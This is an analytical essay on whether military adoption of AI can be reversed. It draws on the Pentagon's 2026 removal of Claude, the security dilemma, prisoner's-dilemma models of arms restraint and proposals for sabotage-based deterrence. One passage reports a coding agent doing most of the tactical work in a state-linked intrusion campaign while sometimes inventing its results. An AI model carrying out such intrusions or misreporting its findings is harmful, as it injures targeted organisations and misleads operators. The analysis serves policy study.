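These arguments apply less well to AI because a trained model's skills are stored in a file that anyone can copy exactly. Training can give a model skills that no engineer could write down as rules, such as recognising a vehicle under camouflage netting. In a human analyst, that skill would be tacit knowledge, and the army would lose it when the analyst retired. A copy of the model would keep the skill even if nobody used it for fifty years, though someone would still need a machine that could run it. Anyone who stole the file would also get much more than Fuchs gave the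 Soviet Union, because they would have the finished model rather than a description of how to make one.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's mechanism mostly does not apply to models, but it still applies to the people and equipment needed to use them. In *Sovereign by necessity*, a draft paper that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask how much AI capability a state can keep under its own control. In June 2026 the US government required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other states keep open-weight models on their own computers as a fallback. But they call possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient", because the state also needs enough hardware to run the model and people who can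 test, adapt and operate it.

They estimate that secure national computing for this purpose would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to national needs would cost a few million, and independent testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions a year. These rough figures are for government offices and critical infrastructure. An army would also need equipment that works in the field and under attack.

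It would also need current military data, such as recordings of enemy radar, and realistic trials against an opponent who tries to fool the model. Its operators would need to have seen the system fail often enough to know when to distrust it, which is tacit knowledge that can't be downloaded.

The file also does not give its holder the ability to build a successor. Training keeps getting cheaper, so "a determined state can always build last year's model", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it. But keeping up with the leading developers takes billions of dollars, plus know-how that those companies have accumulated and that money alone does not buy. Gilli and Gilli make a similar point about fighter aircraft.

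Cyber operations challenge the view that the need to reorganise will slow military use of AI. Woodward and Rogoyski recount an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and the group's other tools were unsophisticated and largely open source. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's reports because it sometimes invented results. The account comes from Anthropic alone, but if it is right, a small team can get military value from AI without reorganising an army. In Horowitz's terms, such uses are cheap and require little organisational change, so they should spread fast and be easy to resume. An army-wide targeting system requires much more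 change.

### What would decay, and how fast it would come back

Suppose an army stopped using AI for targeting and planning for ten years, while civilian companies kept developing and using AI. No army has done this, so the times below are rough judgements for a state with a large AI industry.

| Part of the capability | State after ten years | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Intact, but far behind newer models | Days to weeks |
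| Computing hardware | Worn out or obsolete | Months with civilian data centres, years without |
| Military data | Readable, but out of date | Months in wartime, longer in peace |
| Testing | Specialists gone | One to three years |
| Operators and routines | Mostly gone | One to three years |
| Ability to train a successor | Alive in civilian companies | Months to adapt a civilian model |

The hardware row draws on the British experience that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Britain raised its public AI computing capacity roughly tenfold within a year of a new government plan, but power and cooling for the largest data centres take years to arrange. The figures for testing and operators draw on the case of Fogbank, a warhead material. The NNSA allowed two years to relearn how to make it and needed somewhat more. The analogy is loose, because training a targeting staff is quite unlike making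 a material. An army at war might move faster and accept more mistakes.

The last row would be very different for a state without leading AI companies. Such a state could adapt a foreign open-weight model in months, but Woodward and Rogoyski think it unrealistic for it to train frontier models.

Civilian industry also makes AI harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that civilian nuclear power would preserve some bomb-making skills. Civilian AI would preserve far more of the skills needed for military AI, because the same engineers, chips and general models are used for both. A pause long enough to erase those skills would have to cover civilian AI as well, and hardly anyone proposes that.

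An army that gave up a use of AI would therefore lose mainly the military part of the ability, which consists of current data, testers, operators and the routines that connect them. Rebuilding these might delay a breakout by one to three years if the units that did the work had really disbanded. If the army kept a small team practicing with fresh data, much as the NNSA kept its pilot plant, the delay could shrink to months.

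## How armed forces come to depend on AI and what it takes to remove it

An army would lose its AI testers, operators and routines only if something first made it stop using AI. Those who argue that military adoption of AI is irreversible assume that nothing will, because dependence makes removal too difficult. The Pentagon unintentionally tested part of this assumption in 2026. On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it ordered its staff to phase out Claude, then the only large language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) publicly known to run on its classified networks.

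David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change or stop it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which was hard to remove partly because car makers had designed engines to run on it. Governments did eventually remove it, so an established technology can still be changed, though with difficulty. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later.

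### How embedding happens

An AI model is of little use to an army unless it can run on classified networks. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put its models on such networks for the government. A model also needs data in a form it can use. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that the data programme of the Pentagon's central AI office covers 800 sources and reaches about 3 million users, and that the Defense Logistics Agency is trying to settle on one authoritative source where staff used to consult several systems. Because a new supplier's model can use the same data, this work makes it easier to change models, but it also gives the army another reason to keep using AI.

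Staff then build routines around the model. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said in November 2026 that his team had built an AI agent, a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that the agent cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A unit that does this task once a week needs two and a half people working 40-hour weeks without the agent, and less than half of one person's time with it. Once the unit has given the other staff new duties, it has to take them off those duties to return to the old method. Hetrick's figures cover a single task and come from the team that built the tool.

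Some routines are part of larger software. Palantir, a defence technology company, operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Reuters found that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to replace Claude. Suppliers can speed up this dependence by sending engineers to work inside the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Claude had become "deeply embedded" while other AI companies were slower to send theirs (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

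Security officials must also approve a model before it can be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months. These reviews delay the first supplier but later protect it from competitors, who must go through the same process.

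Meanwhile, the staff get used to the model, and most of what they learn about its faults applies only to that model. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to leave too much to a machine), worries that the bias gets slightly worse just after a switch to a new model, when users still check for the old model's mistakes but the new one makes different ones.

Manual skills probably fade more slowly. Army recruiters can now ask a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which waiver an applicant needs, when they might otherwise have asked a senior colleague. This saves senior recruiters time, but in ten years the senior recruiters will be people who learned the job by asking the chatbot. Some managers are speeding this up. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who turns away staff whose work has not been through AI at least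 once.

Planners also come to assume the output that AI makes possible. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated early in the Iran war that the US military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A campaign at that pace needs enough aircraft, munitions and crews to sustain it, and officers who have arranged these are likely to plan the next campaign for the same pace. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that the reorganisation a new way of fighting requires makes it hard to adopt. Once a force has reorganised, the new way of fighting is also hard to abandon.

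Allies may also come to rely on Maven. Some of them share intelligence with the United States through it, according to a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline. If the Pentagon shut Maven down, it would have to offer these governments another way to share intelligence, and they would have their own reasons to object.

### How far it has gone

Maven is deeply embedded in intelligence analysis. The BBC's sources said analysts use it to find satellite images and drone footage, which Claude and other language models then processed, for example to identify potential targets. Officials often used the results in one-page briefs for their superiors. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion. But in March Kahn described Claude as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Removing Claude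 would have slowed the people choosing targets without affecting the weapons.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, has many more users but is less deeply embedded in the military's work. It had 80,000 users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The count was almost 1.7 million in early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and a September report gave more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). These figures mix daily, weekly and total users, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Still, the department built the portal for a little over 3 million soldiers, civilians and contractors, and most of them now seem to use it.

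However, armed forces can use AI without depending on it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Such a user could stop using GenAI.mil tomorrow and lose little. Access evidently varies, since in July a Pentagon task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

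Army Cyber Command may be moving towards deeper dependence on AI. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* reports that the command began in April with agents for a few roles, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. People still check all the agents' work, and the command decides step by step what agents may do alone. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says that the technology is "here to stay" but that agents will not replace his staff. If agents do take over posts, they will be harder to remove, because the command will no longer have people trained for the work.

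National policy encourages all of this. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered security agencies to adopt AI faster. He gave them 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but an agency head may waive this requirement for up to a year, for example to meet operational needs. The waiver makes allowance for AI that is already embedded, since agencies would not need it if they could drop any supplier at once.

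In the memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Using several suppliers is the kind of remedy Collingridge had in mind, because it makes a bad choice of supplier easy to correct. But it doesn't make the use of AI itself easier to reverse, and may make it harder, because an army with three interchangeable models can easily drop any one of them and will seldom have to practise working without any. The memorandum's other orders, for new computing centres, shared data and AI training for staff, also deepen the commitment to AI.

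Other armed forces use AI too, but outsiders know less about how much they depend on it. With systems such as Habsora, Israel reportedly produced targets some 700 times as fast as before, a pace that analysts working by hand could not match. In Ukraine, some drones can finish an attack by themselves after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Without that software, Ukraine would miss more targets in a war for its survival, even if its soldiers could easily relearn the old method. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". The country has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders see mostly plans, research and purchases, which reveal little about which AI systems its commanders could do without.

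### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In September 2025 the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all but two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

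Anthropic justified its two exceptions by saying that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It also said that mass surveillance of Americans violates their fundamental rights. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

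The Pentagon replied that the law already forbade the uses Anthropic feared, and that a supplier should not add further limits. It also worried about losing the model during a fight. After American forces captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro in a raid in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic calls the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled asking himself what would happen if the software refused a request during the next raid. He raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realised they had no alternative supplier.

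This fits the Collingridge dilemma. A second supplier would have been easy to add in 2024, before Maven's developers had built so much on Claude, but the leadership saw the danger only in 2026. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

The fear of a sudden refusal later became somewhat less convincing. By the time of the appeal, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and updates, and on past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed. In November, Michael also complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with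 Anthropic's account, in which only two restrictions were left.

### Seven months of removal

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so. On 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

In a memo of 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Companies had the same amount of time to stop using them on Pentagon contracts. Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no workable alternative. Each request had to include a plan for reducing the risk.

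CBS News reported that the systems in question included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, but this does not mean that Claude helped to control nuclear weapons. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and Kahn's account suggests the same.

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Both may have been right, because installing a model is quick but approving everything connected to it takes much longer.

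Some staff also resisted the order by continuing to build new workflows with Claude and putting off replacing it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline. Others complied but lost time. One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in programs like Microsoft Excel.

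Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on such networks. The Pentagon still faced some limits from its suppliers. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the department's demand for full flexibility, then added protections against surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted after a public backlash. For unclassified work, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

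On 10 September, two weeks after Hegseth's deadline, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. He added that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

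But several people familiar with the matter, including former officials and contractors, told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was part of Maven and did much of its intelligence work there. If both claims were right, Michael was either wrong about Maven or using a narrower definition of the work that had moved. Palantir might have changed the platform's standard model while some units kept older workflows that still used Claude. Exemptions could also explain some of the late use.

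It is hard to know which account to believe. Michael was defending a policy he had helped make, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and may have had outdated information. The department issued its statement only after the BBC asked about continuing use. It is therefore uncertain by several months when Maven stopped using Claude, and the only evidence for the department-wide end date is the department's own statement.

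On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two legal designations of Anthropic, partly because it punished the company for its public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

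That same day, Michael was asked on television whether the Pentagon still used Claude. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said it did not use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer was narrower than the October statement. In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government. Some defensive cyber use may therefore continue, though an offhand answer on television is weak evidence for that.

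### Substitution without withdrawal

The Pentagon replaced its main classified language model in about seven months during a war. This was well under Saunders's estimate, though more than five weeks past Hegseth's deadline. Officials may have hurried the approvals, or Palantir may have been able to put new models into a platform that already had approval. Officials may also have accepted more risk than usual, in which case more errors will show up later.

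It is also unclear how good the replacements are. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. A contractor had earlier told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither cited test results, and the models had changed between the two statements.

But the Pentagon kept using AI for this work. It switched to other companies' models to sort intelligence and search for targets, so this is a case of replacing AI models rather than withdrawing AI. Replacement and withdrawal require different things at each stage of embedding.

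| What depends on the model | To change supplier | To end the use |
|---|---|---|
| Data and network access | Reuse most of it | Leave it idle |
| Workflows and agents | Rebuild and test them | Do the work by hand, or drop it |
| Security approval | Approve the new model | No new approval |
| Staff habits | Learn the new model's faults | Relearn manual methods and add people |
| Plans | Little change if the new model is as good | Plan for slower work and fewer targets |
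| Allies | Little change if the platform stays | Offer another way to share intelligence |

Withdrawal is technically simpler, because nobody has to approve or rebuild anything. An army could switch the software off in a day, but for as long as it went without AI, it would get less done or need extra people to make up the difference. Seven months is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum time for withdrawal. The case also doesn't show whether the Pentagon would have accepted that loss, since it never had to.

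The reported return to Excel was the closest thing to a withdrawal. It shows that some staff could still do the work without AI in 2026, as one would expect after about a year of using Claude. After fifteen years of working with AI, a force might have few people who could. The report covers only some tasks, however, and leaves out how much longer they took. The official who described the change called it wasteful, which suggests that the staff could manage without Claude but saw no good reason to.

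Reuters reported that officials and contractors were weighing whether to move quickly to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly if the Pentagon reversed its decision. A state that expected an arms control agreement to fail would have the same reason to store its agents and workflows so that it could quickly resume using them.

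## Why a state hesitates to withdraw first

A government that ended a military use of AI altogether would have to consider what its rivals would do. If a rival secretly kept that use, the government might find out only in the next war. The Pentagon did not have this worry about China when it removed Claude, because American forces went on using AI. The argument for irreversibility assumes that this worry will stop any state from giving up military AI while a rival might keep it.

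### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis thought the British were half right but often overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany. Because no higher authority enforces states' promises, even governments that all want to keep things as they are may arm against one another.

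Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a more vulnerable one may have to act on the first ambiguous sign. A state's reluctance to give up AI should therefore depend on what it uses the AI for and how vulnerable it is. A large country that returned its supply planning to human staff would lose some efficiency while it waited to see whether its rival had done the same. If Ukraine gave up the software that lets a drone complete its attack after its signal is jammed, it might lose ground at once.

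Jervis also argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. AI makes them hard to tell apart, since software that finds an invading column in drone footage can also find targets for an invasion. The evidence on whether AI favours defence is mixed. Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that drones over Ukraine make it hard to gather troops for an assault unseen, which helps the defender. But he also thought AI might make wars more likely. People often overestimate what it can do, which could make governments overconfident. Rivals cannot count each other's algorithms as they count tanks, so they may disagree about which is stronger.

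### The pressure of speed

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) explains how the dilemma could push armed forces to automate more than they want to. Scharre thought people and machines made the best decisions together, but machines alone were faster. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were faster, even if they were bad. A force that waits for a person to approve each shot might lose to a less careful one. If it automates to keep up, neither side gains a lead, and both have less control over how a war escalates or ends.

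Scharre compared this with stock markets, where trading programs that act in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but states at war have no regulator to impose such rules. Haste can also do damage before a war begins, if armies skip tests to field a system early. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

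The strength of the pressure depends on the task. A warship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and navies have had automatic defences for this since at least the 1980s. Most planning allows more time. Speed in one part of a war may also not decide its outcome. American forces chose targets very fast in the war with Iran, yet neither Ferguson nor Arquilla thinks the United States succeeded. Scharre expects a general shift to warfare too fast for people to make decisions. He also thinks that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first.

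### Whether states are in an arms race

Scharre nevertheless rejected the phrase "AI arms race". He used political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which competition between comparable rivals makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth during arms races at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 25. Military AI fell far short of this. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In 2025 Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" over whose organisations learn to use the technology.

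The United States has since pursued that contest more urgently, as Trump's June 2026 memorandum and the rapid spread of GenAI.mil show. This still doesn't amount to an arms race in Wallace's sense, but his test suits AI poorly because private companies pay for most of the development, so an army can gain a great deal of capability without a visible jump in its budget. Even without an arms race, the fear that restraint will help the other side is enough to make a state hesitate to withdraw first, and Kritski and Almeida found that fear in both Washington and Beijing.

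Calling the competition a race can make it worse. Scharre advised governments to avoid the term because a rival that believes it is in a race may encourage its engineers to skip safety tests.

### When mutual restraint can last

Game theorists often use the prisoner's dilemma to study this kind of fear. Suppose two rivals agree to ban one military use of AI. In each period, each state either complies or secretly cheats. The values below for each state's results are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

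| What happens | Payoff | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats while its rival complies | T | 5 |
| Both comply | R | 3 |
| Both cheat | P | 1 |
| It complies while its rival cheats | S | 0 |

If the states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever its rival does, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

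Real rivals meet again, so they can punish cheating. Suppose each state complies until it catches the other and then never complies again. A cheater gets T for the k periods before its rival catches it, and P in every later period. A state that complies gets R throughout. Let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, between 0 and 1. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

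R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^k/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the rival detects cheating after one period, δ must be at least 0.5. If detection takes four periods, δ must be at least about 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. A government that expects to lose office or go to war soon may care too little about the future to meet that condition. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, therefore looked for ways to lengthen "the shadow of the future" and stressed that states must be able to recognise defection.

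The formula assumes immediate retaliation. But if the honest state has disbanded its AI units, it must first rebuild them, and the cheater keeps its advantage in the meantime. If each period is three months, and detecting the cheating and rebuilding the units each take a year, k would be 8 and δ would have to be about 0.92.

Jervis suggested dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at a time. If cheating on one small part of an agreement is worth only 3.5 instead of 5, but still ends the whole arrangement, the right-hand side of the formula falls to 0.2. Even with a delay of four periods, δ then needs to be only about 0.67. This favours limits on particular uses of AI over one broad renunciation, provided that a state would end the whole arrangement over a small violation.

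If retaliation is permanent, a single mistake can also end mutual restraint for good. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities until German bombers strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation, and the restraint collapsed.

### If one side could win for good

The calculation changes completely if cheating can produce a lead so large that the rival can never retaliate. The cheater then gets T in every period, which is more than R however much it cares about the future. More realistically, a government might see some chance, q, of such a lead. The condition becomes

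δ^k ≥ (T − R)/[(1 − q)(T − P)]

With the same values and detection after one period, a 20 percent chance raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.63. Above 50 percent, no value of δ is high enough for the threat of retaliation to sustain the agreement.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to speed up every kind of weapons research. They say it might find hidden submarines or stop incoming missiles, and so give one state a "strategic monopoly" that cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

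In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI could make a disarming nuclear strike, or a defence against one, reliable enough to trust. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in the real world, while the defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from networks. His argument applies only to states with well-prepared nuclear forces, so a decisive lead over other states remains possible.

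Leads in AI itself have so far been short, with open models trailing closed ones by three to seven months. An article on the website Lawfare argues that a temporary lead brings little advantage, because military technologies have always spread to rivals able to build them and AI will spread faster. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, from the US research organisation RAND, compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through a country, with no clear finish when the first powerful system is built. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems do all AI research without people (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). The lags measured so far can't settle this, because they come from a time when people still directed the research.

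A state's belief that its rival could gain a decisive lead could be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state may attack to prevent a lead that its rival could never have achieved.

### If each side prefers restraint

Some agreements are easier to keep because cheating is unattractive even when it succeeds. Jervis illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that someone else will.

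Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 5, cheating alone at 3, mutual cheating at 1 and being cheated at 0. It should comply if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to comply. If being cheated would be a catastrophe, valued at −9, the rival has to be at least five-sixths likely to comply. Two governments can therefore agree on the best outcome and still fail to reach it, because one of them would lose too much if it complied and the other cheated.

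Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is probably a stag hunt. A state that automated the decision would risk launching on a false alarm, even if its rival kept people in charge. Targeting software looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, since an army gains most from it when the enemy has none. Governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* studies the choice the United States and China face over AI that matches people across most tasks. According to RAND's newsletter, each could race, fearing the other will gain a decisive edge, or both could conclude that the risks of haste outweigh the benefits of being first.

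### How states behave in war

James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, that states complied mainly when their enemies did. Treaties helped them coordinate, but a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare," though domestic institutions made democracies somewhat more likely to keep complying after an enemy stopped.

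States do occasionally give up a weapon alone. Lamberth and Scharre mention that Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet unilaterally during the First World War, though it gave up little of military value. Morrow's evidence therefore makes it unlikely that a state will give up a valuable use of AI alone, but it also shows that states can restrain themselves together even while they fight. However, many of the acts he studied, such as shelling with gas, leave victims or witnesses who know what was done. An enemy that has been bombed may not know whether software chose the target.

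### A disarmed world ready to rearm

Even a successful agreement might create a new danger. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling asked why people expected a world without nuclear weapons to be safer than one with some. He doubted that states could be divided simply into those with the bomb and those without. He had once written that Switzerland does not really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. Former nuclear powers would likewise keep the ability to rearm, and what would matter was how many weapons each could make and how soon.

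Schelling then imagined that a major war had begun or was approaching. Each government would have to assume that the others were rearming, and would hurry to do the same. Inspectors would be little help, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. The first state to finish a few weapons could destroy its rivals' laboratories or demand surrender. Schelling wrote that governments fearing this would keep rearmament plans on high alert even in peacetime, and that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

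Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that a few bombs can destroy cities but are poor at defeating armies, so rearming first would be worth less than Schelling thought. He added that major powers would disarm only after their relations had improved and they had arranged a swift conventional response to cheating. His disarmed world is therefore calmer partly because he assumes these conditions. Relations can worsen again, and as Jervis noted, no government can bind its successors.

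Schelling gave part of another answer. States might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament promptly, or even agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. Such a promise works best if breakout is equally slow for everyone. The example below assumes that a cheater's rival starts rebuilding only when it detects the cheating, and that detection takes six months. It also assumes that a force that keeps a small team in practice can rebuild in three months, while one without such a team needs two years. All times count from the moment the cheater starts.

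| Starting position | Cheater ready | Rival ready | Cheater's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep a team | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Both disband | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Only the cheater keeps a team | 3 months | 27 months or more | 24 months or more |

In the last row, the rival detects the cheating after 6 months and needs another 24, so it would be ready at 30 months, giving the cheater a lead of 27 months. The table's lower figures would apply if the rival detected the work as soon as the cheater was ready.

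Equality therefore shortens the lead more than slowness does, but slowness gives the rival more warning. If both states disband their teams, the rival learns of the cheating 18 months before the cheater is ready, and has time to protest, build alliances or prepare other defences.

A state can restart a stored military AI model in days or weeks, so if the staff around the model stayed in practice, an agreement could not rely on a violator needing a long time to redeploy it. An honest state that disbanded its units would be badly exposed to a rival that secretly kept some. It might be safer to let both sides keep a small team of equal size, although they would lose the warning time that slow redeployment provides.

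However, Schelling's worst fear applies less to AI than to nuclear weapons. A state that restarts its targeting software first can choose targets faster, but this doesn't destroy its rival's software or ordinary forces, so the rush to be first should be weaker for most uses. Cyber operations are a possible exception, because an early attack might disable the computers the other side needs in order to recover.

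### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states restrain their rivals by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to produce a strategic monopoly or an AI beyond human control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. It does not depend on trust or, at first, on a treaty. They think a voluntary halt to dangerous AI development would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt, and because nobody could verify compliance.

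A state would escalate in steps, first spying on the project, then secretly damaging its training runs, then openly attacking its data centres or power plants through computer networks. Physical strikes would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are hard to prevent because the largest data centres are visible and vulnerable to missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and still not stop hackers or disloyal staff. To avoid misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain in advance what they would attack and why, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

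In the repeated game, punishment comes after the cheater has profited. Sabotage is meant to prevent the profit, so it addresses the case where a decisive lead would make later punishment impossible. But it requires a state to recognise the danger before the cheater's project succeeds.

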